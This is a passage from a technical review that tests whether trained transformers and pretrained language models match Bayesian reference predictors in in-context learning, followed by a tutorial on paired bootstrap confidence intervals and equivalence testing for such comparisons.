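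The rotation task produced the most instructive failure. With integer tokens, the entropy error was 0.12 bits, more than the reference's entire entropy after three pairs that fit a rotation (0.06 bits). Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols new random names in every sequence and stated their cyclic order in a header. The entropy error rose to 1.28 bits, and the implied probability of a rotation was off by 0.92 on average. Renaming the symbols doesn't change the reference, so the error comes from the network. Increasing the network's size to 316 million parameters did not help.

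Two controls narrow down the cause. When the unfamiliar names stayed the same across all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits, so the network doesn't need integers, only symbols with stable meanings. A network trained only to look up positions in the header reached 100% accuracy, while one that had to combine that lookup with modular arithmetic reached 18.6% (guessing gives 6.25%), so the difficulty lies in combining the two steps. A researcher who had tested only integer tokens could have wrongly concluded that transformers infer rotations in general.

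### Predictions that the reference fixes in advance

An overlap between two learning curves is only one kind of evidence, and many networks trained on the same loss would produce it. Feder and Urbanke also use the reference to predict how a trained transformer will respond to situations that were not in its training. They calculate the prediction from the source family, the prior and the test condition, without using the transformer's output.

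Several of their tests use a "product source". Each of its 64 tokens stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8. The first values of successive pairs form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for each value depend on the one before, and the second values form another, independent chain. A forecaster that exploits this independence has to learn two 8 × 8 tables of transition probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table. A setting called depth controls how strongly each row of the smaller tables concentrates probability on a few values.

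In the first test, they shuffled the 64 labels at random and kept the shuffled labels throughout the sequence. The reference still decodes each label into its old pair, and under the old decoding the two values are no longer independent. However long the sequence, the reference can only learn the best approximation by two separate chains. If U and V are the current values and U′ and V′ the next ones, its regret (the loss beyond that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities) approaches

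H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is the average entropy of the next values given the current ones. At depth 4 this limit is 2.237 bits. A transformer that learned the new labelling would do better, and one that always gave all 64 tokens the same probability would have a regret of 2.89 bits.

The two-layer transformer was at 2.309 bits after 1,024 tokens, 0.072 bits above the reference's limit. Most of this difference comes from comparing a finite sequence with a limit, since the reference itself was still at 2.299 bits on the same test sequences. The proper comparison is with that value, which leaves a gap of 0.010 bits. Two separately trained four-layer transformers had regrets of 2.300 and 2.305 bits.

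In the second test, one or both of the two chains get a new transition table after 256 tokens, and neither predictor receives any signal of the change. The reference's forecast is a product of one forecast per chain, so the KL divergences of the two chains add. If a chain contributes a regret of a when its table stays the same and b when it changes, the total is 2a with no change, a + b with one and 2b with two. Two changes therefore add 2b − 2a to the regret, exactly twice what one change adds.

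At depth 4 and 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra regret for two changes was 0.350 bits, against a predicted 0.345, with a standard error of 0.011 bits on the discrepancy. The prediction is twice the transformer's own value for one change (0.173), so the theory predicts only the doubling, not the size of the regret. As Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would pass this test. The result therefore supports the claim that the transformer keeps the chains separate. The direct gap from the reference after two changes, −0.0007 bits with a standard error of 0.0007, is better evidence that the transformer matches the reference. All these figures for the changing source come from a single trained transformer.

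The next test compares a "shared-base" source with a "uniform-base" control. In the shared-base source, all rows of the transition table give higher probability to the same tokens to some extent, so a forecaster can use what followed other tokens to predict what follows a new one. The control's rows have no such common pattern, and the best forecast after a new token is uniform. At depth 1 and 64 tokens, the reference saved 0.799 bits over a uniform forecast on the shared-base source, and an eight-layer transformer saved 0.793. A transformer trained on the control lost less than 0.0006 bits there compared with the uniform forecast, while a simple predictor based on token counts lost 0.337 bits at the same depth and length. The control can therefore distinguish a predictor that uses what followed other tokens only when it is informative from one that favours frequent tokens on any source.

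The last test is of copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed a token the last time it appeared. Feder and Urbanke trained a matched pair of four-layer transformers, one on normal sequences and one on sequences with everything after the first token shuffled, and took the difference in loss as the value of token order. At depth 3 and 64 tokens, this value was 0.262 bits for the reference and 0.263 for the transformers, each with a standard error of about 0.03. At depth 0, order carries no information, so attending to it should increase the loss. It did, but after 32 tokens the increase was 0.067 and 0.061 bits in the two runs, about twice the reference value of 0.031 bits.

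### How the design protects the comparison

The shuffled-label test shows how much precision Feder and Urbanke gain by subtracting losses within each sequence. Some sources are much harder to predict than others, so each predictor's average regret has a standard error of about 0.022 bits. With separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.031 bits, and they could not have detected a gap of 0.010 bits. The paired standard error is 0.0016 bits, which makes the gap detectable despite its small size.

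For the shared-base source, no simple formula exists beyond the first few tokens, so they estimated the reference by random sampling. Besides the limits on numerical error described earlier, they set conditions for each sequence. Independently started sampling runs had to agree by a standard convergence measure, the samples had to be equivalent to at least 200 independent ones, and the standard error of each probability could not exceed 0.005. The probabilities also had to sum to 1 to within one part in ten million before any rescaling. They reported an average only if every sequence in it passed. These conditions depend only on the reference, so choosing sequences on which the transformer does well would not help meet them.

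In one experiment they also measured how many tokens each predictor needs before its regret falls to 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 bits. They first chose these targets and a grid of 26 sequence lengths, then generated new test sequences and saved all the reference forecasts, and only then ran the transformer on the sequences. Across four combinations of depths, six of the twelve comparisons gave the same length for both predictors, and the other six differed by one step of the grid, or just under 20%.

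The agreement does not always hold outside the training family. Feder and Urbanke took the transformer trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and gave it 128 tosses at 0.2 followed by tosses at 0.8. The reference weighs all tosses equally, so it needs about as many new tosses as old ones before it favors 0.8. The transformer switched sooner, and 100 tosses after the change in bias its regret was 0.174 bits lower than the reference's. Such sequences are extremely rare in training, so training does little to make a network match the reference on them.

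### Where two-layer models fall short

A two-layer transformer that ends up close to the reference can still be far from it after fewer tokens. On the ordinary product source, its gap is below 0.01 bits after 1,024 tokens but reaches 0.124 bits after 32. In the shuffled-label test, the gap is 0.209 bits after 32 tokens and 0.010 bits at the end. Four-layer transformers with the same amount of training reduced the 32-token gap in that test to 0.062 bits.

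The shortfall is larger and lasts longer when the structure is hidden. In another version of the product source, the tokens are 16 labels for pairs of values (2 × 8), and the assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence. The reference averages over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments. Feder and Urbanke add a second Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 labels as one ordinary Markov chain. Its loss shows what a network could achieve without discovering the structure.

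| Predictor | Training sequences (millions) | Regret after 1,024 tokens, run 1 (bits) | Run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.038 | – |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | – | 0.124 | – |
| Two layers | 6.4 | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four layers | 25.6 | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The two-layer network's regret of 0.13 bits is no evidence that it found the pairs, because the second predictor, which knows nothing about them, does just as well. Without that comparison, somebody might call the result a match because it is only about 0.1 bits above the reference. The result doesn't show that the network works like the second predictor either, since two very different forecasters can have the same average regret. The eight-layer networks are far below 0.124 bits, which is good evidence that they use the hidden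 structure.

The four-layer rows show why one training run isn't enough. The two runs differ by 0.05 bits, more than 50 times the standard error of either gap across test sequences. A researcher with only the first run would have concluded, with a very narrow confidence interval, that four layers barely help. Two runs are enough to show that the outcome varies, but too few to estimate how much it typically varies. The comparison across sizes is also imperfect, since Feder and Urbanke used a different learning-rate schedule for the eight-layer networks.

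The shared-base source shows the same pattern. After 64 tokens at depth 0, the gaps were 0.217 and 0.220 bits for the two-layer transformers and 0.007 and 0.003 bits for the eight-layer ones.

### References fitted to the model

In all these experiments, the transformer's output has no influence on the reference curve. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combine fixed references with a fitted one. In one task, each training sequence consists of random draws from one of a set of urns with fixed contents. They compare the transformer with a memorising Bayesian predictor, whose prior covers only the urns used in training, and a generalising one, whose prior covers every possible urn composition. Their linear regression and classification tasks have the same structure.

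The training sequences come only from the fixed set of urns, so the memorising predictor has the lowest expected training loss. Yet transformers trained on many urns behave more like the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of urns, they first approach the generalising predictor, then move towards the memorising one. A researcher who assumed that training had reached its optimum would have used the wrong reference for much of the run.

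Wurgaft and colleagues locate a transformer between the memorising and generalising predictors by subtracting its distance to the memorising predictor from its distance to the generalising one, dividing by the distance between the predictors, and rescaling the result. The score is 0 if the transformer coincides with the generalising predictor and 1 if it coincides with the memorising one. A score of 0.5 could mean that it lies halfway between them or that it is equally far from both and resembles neither, so the absolute distances, which they also report, are needed to distinguish these cases.

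Wurgaft and colleagues then model the transformer as a weighted average of the two predictors. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it explains the training data and how complex it is, and three free parameters set the strength of these effects. They fit these parameters to the transformer's behaviour and report that the resulting formula predicts its outputs "almost perfectly" throughout training.

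A close fit of this kind supports a different claim from a match with a fixed reference. For the two coin priors in the previous section, one reference gives heads a probability of 0.800 after ten heads in a row, and the other gives 0.917. A network that answers 0.85 is 0.013 bits from the first and 0.029 bits from the second, so it fails both comparisons at a tolerance of 0.01 bits. But a weighted average of the two references with 43% on the second matches the network exactly, and some weight would match any answer between the two. A high R-squared after fitting has the same limitation, because the fit used the network's answers to choose the curve.

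The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues is much more constrained than this example, since the same three parameters must account for many combinations of training length and number of tasks. It also predicts the transformer's behaviour on combinations they left out of the fit. This is evidence for the form of the trade-off between fit and complexity, because the left-out results could not influence the parameters. The evidence is stronger when the new conditions are further from the fitted ones, since a smooth curve can often fill in a missing point between its neighbours. In a more demanding test, they predicted and then found that the training time before a transformer switches from generalising to memorising grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks.

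## Tests on pretrained language models

Unlike in the controlled experiments, nobody knows the prior behind a pretrained language model's training text. If such a model doesn't match a researcher's reference, it may be a poor Bayesian forecaster or a good one with a different prior. The distance between the model's predictions and the reference isn't enough to tell which.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to test a condition that any Bayesian forecaster must meet, whatever its prior. The other is to specify a prior, compute its posterior predictive, and measure how far each model's predictions are from it, without claiming that training pushed the model towards it.

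### The martingale property

Observations are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that heads then tails is as probable as tails then heads. Tosses of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias are exchangeable. De Finetti proved the converse, that anyone who treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable forecasts as if it came from independent draws with a hidden parameter, which itself came from some prior.

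Exchangeability implies the martingale property, meaning that the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one, given the same history. A language model forecasts only the next observation, so to forecast a later one, a researcher lets the model generate the observations in between and averages its forecasts over many such continuations.

If the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the first toss lands heads, the forecast probability of heads on the second toss is 2/3. To forecast the third toss, the forecaster first draws an imaginary second toss from its own forecast. This toss is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average forecast is still 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, because the imaginary toss contains no new information.

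Suppose a second forecaster agrees with the first except that it overreacts to streaks and gives heads a probability of 0.9 after two heads. Its average forecast for the third toss is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.77, so it has become more confident of heads purely from its own output.

Passing this test proves little. A forecaster that always gives heads 50% has the martingale property and never learns anything.

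### Violations in language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 (in two sizes), GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

The tests used coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts about patients. In the texts, half of the patients have a symptom, and a disease affects 70% of those with the symptom and 30% of those without it. The prompt described the type of distribution, stated that the draws were independent, and listed the observations (20, 50 or 100 for coins and numbers). The model then generated 200 continuations, each half or twice as long as the list.

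One test statistic, which detects drift, is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. Another compares how strongly each generated value is related to the next value and to later ones. Both should be zero on average. To measure how much they would vary by chance, Falck and colleagues drew 300 sets of continuations from a Bayesian forecaster with a uniform prior and calculated 95% intervals. The choice of prior had little effect. In one setting with 50 tosses, a prior that strongly favoured tails changed the intervals by only about 0.0001.

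With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the intervals, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 generated tosses. On the normally distributed numbers, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. On the patient texts, both models tested (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) clearly violated it.

Falck and colleagues expected some failures on long continuations. If a model has a small probability p of going off track at each step, it goes off track at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 1%, that probability is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100 steps. So they kept the continuations fairly short and removed those whose averages were outliers.

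They also tested whether uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate. They computed the share of heads in each continuation, then measured how much this share varied between continuations. This spread should fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed tosses. It fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. The rate alone is a weak test, because they used a fair coin and continuations half as long as the observed data. In that setting, the spread of a forecaster that always predicts 50% shrinks at the same rate and is only about 18% below the Bayesian one.

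### What a violation refutes

A violation shows that the model isn't treating the observations as exchangeable over that length of continuation. Falck and colleagues conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. Their conclusion follows if "Bayesian" means exact inference about independent draws. But a Bayesian who suspects that the coin's bias drifts, or that people who write down "random" tosses avoid long streaks, would also fail the test. The prompt's statement that the draws are independent makes such a prior harder to defend, but that statement may have little effect on a model's predictions.

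The intervals also show only that a violation is detectable, and it could still be harmless. Falck and colleagues derive how quickly the violations should shrink as the data grow, but they don't set a numerical tolerance for 50 or 100 observations.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, take the violations as given and examine how much they increase log loss. Suppose the reference for the next toss is 50%, and a model gives heads 60% when the prompt lists the earlier tosses in one order and 40% when it lists them in another. The average of the two forecasts matches the reference, but either forecast alone has an expected log loss 0.03 bits higher than the reference's. Their theorem generalises this example. The expected KL divergence from the reference for a randomly chosen order equals the divergence of the order-averaged forecast plus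 a non-negative term for the extra loss from relying on a single order.

Chlon and colleagues measured these quantities on two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models. After 256 coin tosses, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecast was 0.020 bits from a Bayesian reference and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011. Each model's forecast had 1% of a uniform forecast mixed in. They point out that these figures can't show whether the models are Bayesian, because with so much data the observed frequency of heads gives nearly the same forecast as the Bayesian reference. The two differ more after four tosses, when the smaller model's order-averaged forecast was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian reference and about 0.145 bits from the observed frequency.

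This comparison has two weaknesses. It puts the model's forecast first in the KL divergence, so the result isn't the gap in log loss. It also covers only the tokens "0" and "1", with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Chlon and colleagues report that after four tosses, the model still gave about 9% of its probability to other tokens. This adds at least 0.14 bits to its log loss, far more than the 0.011 bits. Their evidence supports the claim that the model's forecast is nearly Bayesian once it is restricted to valid answers.

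The loss from order dependence also varies between tasks. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the smaller Qwen model's loss by only 0.003 bits per question. On factual questions that come with unordered pieces of evidence, averaging lowered its loss by 0.15 bits per token. In a prediction task where order was irrelevant, Chlon and colleagues restarted the model's position numbering within each example. This brought the model closer to exchangeability, since its forecasts varied 21 times less with order, but the forecasts were worse, with log loss rising by 0.03 bits.

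Researchers might also be able to recover the missing prior from the model itself. Aswadi and colleagues use predictive Monte Carlo, which, like the uncertainty test above, has a model continue a sequence many times. They then compute the share of heads in each completed sequence. If the model's forecasts are exchangeable, these shares approximate draws from its implicit posterior, or from its implicit prior if the prompt is empty. On a small transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior, both distributions closely matched the correct ones.

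Aswadi and colleagues haven't applied this method of recovering a posterior to language models, and they say they don't know whether it would transfer. The method relies on the model being at least approximately exchangeable over long continuations. In coin-flip experiments, Falck and colleagues found most violations of exchangeability in long continuations. Even in a small transformer trained on regression, the recovered posterior matched neither of two references when the prompt came from outside the training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the transformer departs from both references or the method failed.

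### A reference built from 86 million programs

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, declare a prior instead. Their hypotheses are programs for a minimal computer with a tape of bits and five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, begin a loop and end a loop. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Each additional instruction divides a program's probability by about six, so the prior favours short programs.

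The posterior is then computed as in the bijection task, except that the remaining hypotheses are weighted by their prior instead of equally. The blank tape contains only zeros, which makes zeros easier to output. Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias by averaging the machine with a copy that swaps zeros and ones, and they included both versions of each task.

The tests score models on two kinds of task. In induction, the prompt shows up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program, and the model predicts the output for a new input. In continuation, the prompt reveals an output one bit at a time, and the model gives probabilities for 0, 1 and the end of the string.

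An error in the enumeration would look like an error in every model, so they checked it in several ways. A separately written program reproduced the graphics-card counts exactly for all five-instruction programs on 511 inputs. They also reran a sample of stored programs to confirm their outputs and compared two methods of computing the posterior, which agreed to the last bit. An audit before release found two bugs that no accuracy figure would have revealed. These checks show only that the reference follows from the declared prior.

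Ozelim and Zenil compare forecasts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two forecasts from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit, so it stays finite even when a forecast gives an outcome zero probability. They convert it to a score that is 0 for the worst possible predictor, 1 for the reference, and one half for a "keystroke" predictor that types 0, 1 or END with equal probability.

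### High accuracy, low scores

The panel has 105 serving configurations, each a model and the way a provider or local machine runs it. Of these, 81 expose the probabilities needed for a score, and they cover 46 different models. One of the 46, gpt-oss-20b, is level with the keystroke predictor in distance from the reference, and the rest are farther away.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Worst possible | 0 |
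| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 |
| Bit frequencies in the string so far | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.43 |
| Same frequencies, given the previous symbol | 0.45 |
| Keystroke predictor | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.51 |
| One table of output frequencies for all tasks | 0.60 |
| Reference forecasts averaged over tasks | 0.73 |
| Reference | 1 |

Even so, GPT-4o answered 92% of induction queries correctly after eight examples, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% correctly. Accuracy and score were not significantly correlated across the panel. The scores for the newer commercial models apply only when step-by-step reasoning is off or minimised, because providers expose probabilities only in those modes.

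The two simple predictors that beat the keystroke predictor do no inference about the individual task, but Ozelim and Zenil built both from the reference's forecasts, so nobody could have built them without the reference. The two simple predictors built only from the visible string score 0.41 and 0.45, about the same as many language models. No predictor without access to the reference clearly exceeds one half, so the results don't yet show that a good score is achievable.

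The test can distinguish good inference from bad when the tasks are drawn from the prior. In a validation run on such tasks, a predictor that copied output frequencies and ignored the inputs had a loss 2.2 bits higher than the reference after twelve examples. The language models, however, were tested on a different selection of tasks.

### What the score leaves open

The prompt mentions "one fixed hidden program" but not the machine, the length limit or the prior. A model would therefore get a low score if it updated badly, but also if it updated perfectly from different, reasonable assumptions about programs. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this and say that disclosing the full set-up to the model is a necessary control, which they haven't yet run.

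They also selected the tasks, setting equal quotas for different lengths and levels of complexity because short, simple outputs dominate under the prior. A reference is optimal only for data from its own prior, and the selected tasks are far enough from that prior that the reference loses 2.65 bits per symbol on the continuation tasks, while the keystroke predictor loses 1.59. Of the 80 configurations with scores on both kinds of task, 39 predicted the actual symbols better than the reference did. A score below one half therefore doesn't mean that a model forecasts worse than random typing.

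The reference often predicts the end-of-string symbol too early. No selected output is shorter than three bits, yet the reference gives the end an average probability of 37% after one bit and 82% after two, so a model that correctly expects the string to continue loses points. Where the reference gave an ending a probability of at least 50%, the string ended 20% of the time, and the models' average forecast was 24%. The models also make errors where the reference is more accurate. When it gave an ending a probability below 10%, the string ended in 0.7% of cases, but the models gave 43%.

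Disagreement about when strings end accounts for 89% of the continuation divergence. When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the forecasts of 0 against 1, the main finding held: 69 of 80 configurations were still farther from the reference than the keystroke predictor, with an average divergence of 0.121 bits compared with 0.057 for the predictor. But the ranking of models changed so much that its correlation with the original ranking is only 0.18. The reported lack of improvement with model size therefore mostly reflects when models expect strings to end.

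Induction has a different problem, because its score compares forecasts only over the outputs that the remaining programs allow. In 63% of the combinations of task and number of examples, only one output remains, so every predictor, even the worst possible, has a divergence of zero. After eight examples, this happens in 93% of tasks, which leaves about eight informative tasks out of 120, or four mirrored pairs. Ozelim and Zenil find that the average induction score is 0.41 over all numbers of examples and 0.49 with seven or more, but the 0.49 is based on very few informative cases and has a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.61.

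The panel's induction references also use only programs of up to six instructions. With the complete set of 86 million programs, 76 of the 81 configurations are below one half on induction, down from 80.

Prompt formatting also affected the results. Using the letter x instead of a full stop to mark the end of a string changed the continuation divergence by up to 0.24 bits. Some changes to the chat template left the models unable to answer, and their almost uniform forecasts raised their scores. Ozelim and Zenil, who found these effects, warn against reading much into any single model's distance from the keystroke predictor.

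### Bounds for rival priors

A critic can always argue that the models use another prior, so Ozelim and Zenil also derive limits on how much a rival prior could explain. If a Bayesian forecaster mixes many hypotheses and gives the reference a weight of c, it assigns any sequence at least c times the probability that the reference does. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the reference's by at most log₂(1/c) bits, however long the sequence. With a weight of 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits.

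A second bound doesn't depend on the reference. Every string in the benchmark is the output of some program. If a forecaster mixes deterministic programs and gives weight c to those that produce the true string, its total loss on that string can't exceed log₂(1/c) bits. A model's measured loss therefore puts an upper limit on this weight. The models lost more than 10 bits on 86.7% of nearly 24,000 combinations of configuration and string, and more than 20 bits on 39.3%. When Ozelim and Zenil allowed for variation between model families and tasks, the lower ends of the 95% intervals were 68% and 21%.

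A loss above 10 bits is ordinary for these strings. The keystroke predictor loses log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per symbol, so it loses more than 10 bits on every string of six or more bits, which is half of the sample. The reference loses about 17 bits on an average string. Only losses above 20 bits suggest unusually poor forecasts, since the keystroke predictor never loses more than 14.3 bits. Excluding the loss from predicting endings reduces the share above 20 bits from 39.3% to 8.4%.

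Neither bound can rule out Bayesian inference here, because the strings have at most nine symbols, including the end marker, and a critic can always propose a prior that gives the truth even less weight. Much longer strings would make the test stricter, since the loss of any Bayesian forecaster with such a prior must eventually level off.

A similar issue arises when the models change their answers. With deterministic programs, each example can only eliminate hypotheses, so a Bayesian forecaster's answer can't change once all the remaining programs agree on the query. As examples accumulated, the reference's answer went from wrong to right 406 times and from right to wrong 46 times, and it never changed after the remaining programs agreed. The language models went from wrong to right 13,702 times and from right to wrong 6,545 times, about half as often. This comparison uses only the answers,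 so the end-of-string problem doesn't affect it. But a Bayesian with a different prior could also abandon a correct answer while a rival hypothesis remains, and nobody can observe which hypotheses remain for a language model.

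## Statistical evidence: confidence intervals, significance and equivalence

Any reported gap is an estimate, and repeating the experiment would give a slightly different number. A confidence interval indicates how much the number would vary, but it accounts only for the parts of the experiment that the researcher varied. For example, an interval for the first of Feder and Urbanke's two four-layer transformers would not have indicated the size of the gap for the second.

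### What varies between repetitions

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The researcher therefore has to decide what would vary between repetitions, which depends on the claim.

| What varies | Claim that depends on it | What to resample or repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Test sequences | This network matches the reference on this task | Whole test sequences |
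| Training seeds | Networks trained this way match the reference | Whole training runs |
| Prompts | This language model matches however the task is worded | Prompt wordings |
| Random draws used to compute the reference | Any of these | The calculation of the reference |

Changing the prompt can affect results as much as any other factor in the table, as Ozelim and Zenil found when they changed the end-of-string marker. A researcher who uses only one prompt template can't estimate this variation, so the result applies only to that template.

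Resampling the test sequences can't reveal errors in the reference, because every resample reuses the same stored reference forecasts. The researcher can recompute the reference with new random draws, or derive a bound on its numerical error and widen the confidence interval by that amount at both ends.

### Why the unit is a whole sequence

A test set of 2,000 bijections with 20 positions each gives 40,000 differences in log loss between model and reference. Differences within a sequence can be correlated, so these are not 40,000 independent measurements. For example, a model that misreads the third pair in a sequence may give too much probability to a used-up output at every later position.

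If the difference at each position has variance σ², and any two positions in a sequence have correlation ρ, the average over m positions has variance

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The bracket is 1 when the positions are independent. With 20 positions and a correlation of only 0.2, it is 4.8, so the true standard error is 2.2 times the one that assumes independence. With perfect correlation, the true standard error is 4.5 times as large, because the other 19 positions add no information. Resampling whole sequences accounts for this without an estimate of ρ, because each resampled sequence keeps the correlations among its positions.

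### The paired bootstrap

For a claim about a single network, the procedure is:

1. For every test sequence and position, subtract the reference's log loss from the model's. Average over positions to get one difference per sequence.
2. Draw as many sequences as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. Some will come up several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences of the sequences drawn.
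4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval, and the 500th and the 9,500th are the ends of the 90% interval.

The bootstrap is paired because it keeps the model's loss and the reference's loss on each sequence together, which preserves the precision gained by subtracting one from the other. The same procedure gives a confidence interval for the effect of an ablation when the ablated network is compared with the intact network instead of the reference.

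For a claim about a training procedure, the researcher has to draw training runs as well as sequences in step 2. If all the networks share one test set, the researcher draws runs and sequences separately, then averages the differences for the drawn networks on the drawn sequences. If each network has its own test set, the researcher draws runs first and then sequences within each run.

Medical statistics has the same layered structure. Fogarty and Small (2014), in *Equivalence Testing for Functional Data*, compared a spirometer, the standard instrument for measuring lung function, with a new non-invasive device. Both devices recorded the same 453 breaths from 16 people, giving a pair of 25-point curves for each breath. Their bootstrap keeps every curve whole and every pair together. It draws people first and then adds breath-level deviations, because 453 breaths from 16 people carry less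 information about people in general than one breath each from 453 people would. Training runs correspond to the people in this study, and test sequences to the breaths.

### An example with five training runs

Suppose a researcher trains five transformers on the bijection task with different seeds and measures gaps of 0.010, 0.012, 0.009, 0.015 and 0.011 bits, averaged over the 20 positions. The mean is 0.0114 and the standard deviation is 0.0023, so the standard error of the mean is 0.0023/√5, or 0.00103.

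With so few runs, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the 95% interval uses the t-distribution's multiplier for five values, 2.776, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 0.0114 ± 2.776 × 0.00103, or 0.0085 to 0.0143 bits.

Pooling the test sequences would make the interval too narrow. If each network's gap has a standard error of 0.0005 across its 2,000 test sequences, treating all 10,000 results as independent gives an interval of 0.0110 to 0.0118. This is less than a sixth as wide as the interval computed across seeds, and it excludes average gaps that another five seeds could easily produce.

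The t-interval also leaves out a source of error if all five networks share a test set. An unusually easy set would lower all five gaps together, and the spread between them wouldn't show it. In this example, allowing for the shared test set would widen the interval by at most 11%. Giving each network a fresh test set avoids the problem.

The percentile bootstrap from the previous section works well on 2,000 sequences but badly on five training runs. Listing all 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely resamples of the five values gives a 95% interval of 0.0098 to 0.0134 bits, which is 37% narrower than the t-interval. About three quarters of the difference comes from the multiplier, because the bootstrap doesn't allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. The rest arises because resampled values spread around the sample's own mean, which shrinks the variance estimate to 4/5 of its unbiased value.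 If gaps follow a normal distribution across seeds, an interval this narrow captures the true mean only about 85% of the time. The bootstrap interval is 18% narrower than the t-interval with ten runs and 9% narrower with twenty.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *The Deterministic Horizon*, their study of language models on puzzles, that the bootstrap breaks down with three runs, and they report standard deviations instead. Three values allow only ten different resamples, and one in 27 draws (3.7%) consists of the smallest value three times. Because this is more than the 2.5% below the lower end of a 95% interval, the interval runs from the smallest value to the largest. If the distribution is symmetric, all three values fall on the same side of the true mean 25% of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the mean only 75% of the time.

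Two runs give almost no information about the average gap. The t multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 with two runs, so the gaps of 0.069 and 0.018 bits for Feder and Urbanke's four-layer transformers would give an interval from −0.28 to 0.37 bits.

Even a correct interval for the mean can mislead if some training runs fail badly and the rest succeed. If one run in ten fails, five runs will all succeed 59% of the time, and the interval will then not reflect the failures. When five out of five networks match, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that more than 55% of runs would match, because 0.55⁵ is about 5%. Showing that more than 90% would match requires 29 successes out of 29. The researcher should also fix the number of runs in advance, since adding runs until the result passes raises the error rate.

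### Why a non-significant difference is not a match

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and by convention a difference is significant when p is below 5%. In the five-run example p is about 0.0004, so the gap is significant. The 95% interval consists of all the values the test would not reject (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). Zero isn't among them, so the interval leads to the same conclusion.

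A non-significant difference is not evidence of a match, though researchers sometimes treat it as one. Hemerik is clear that a test which doesn't reject its null hypothesis supports no claim at all. Suppose another researcher trains only three networks and finds gaps of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11 bits. The mean is five times that of the first example, but p is 0.15 and the 95% interval is −0.054 to 0.174. The difference is non-significant because the experiment is too small to estimate it precisely. If non-significance counted as a match, researchers could most easily demonstrate one by collecting as little data as possible. Careful researchers who collected enough data would always find a significant difference, because no trained network equals its reference exactly.

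An equivalence test removes this incentive by making the mismatch the null hypothesis. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). For a tolerance Δ, one test has the null hypothesis that the true gap is Δ or more, and the other that it is −Δ or less. The researcher claims a match only if both tests reject at the 5% level. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −Δ and Δ, because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. Running two tests doesn't require a stricter level, because only one of the null hypotheses can be true, so the chance of wrongly claiming a match is at most 5%.

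In the five-run example, the 90% interval is 0.0092 to 0.0136 bits. This lies within a tolerance of 0.02, so the networks match the reference on average. They also differ from it significantly, because the true average gap can be above zero and still too small to matter. If the reference had a numerical error of up to 0.0006 bits, the upper end of the interval would rise to 0.0142 and the match would still hold. On data from the full prior, the true gap can't be negative, so it could fall outside the tolerance only by exceeding the upper limit. The lower limit matters for signed differences, such as the model's entropy minus the reference's.

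The table compares this example with three other invented experiments, all with a tolerance of 0.02 bits.

| Gaps (bits) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010, 0.012, 0.009, 0.015, 0.011 | 0.0085 to 0.0143 | 0.0092 to 0.0136 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.001, −0.002, 0.003, 0.000, 0.002 | −0.0016 to 0.0032 | −0.0010 to 0.0026 | No | Yes |
| 0.031, 0.036, 0.029, 0.034, 0.035 | 0.0294 to 0.0366 | 0.0302 to 0.0358 | Yes | No, the gap is too large |
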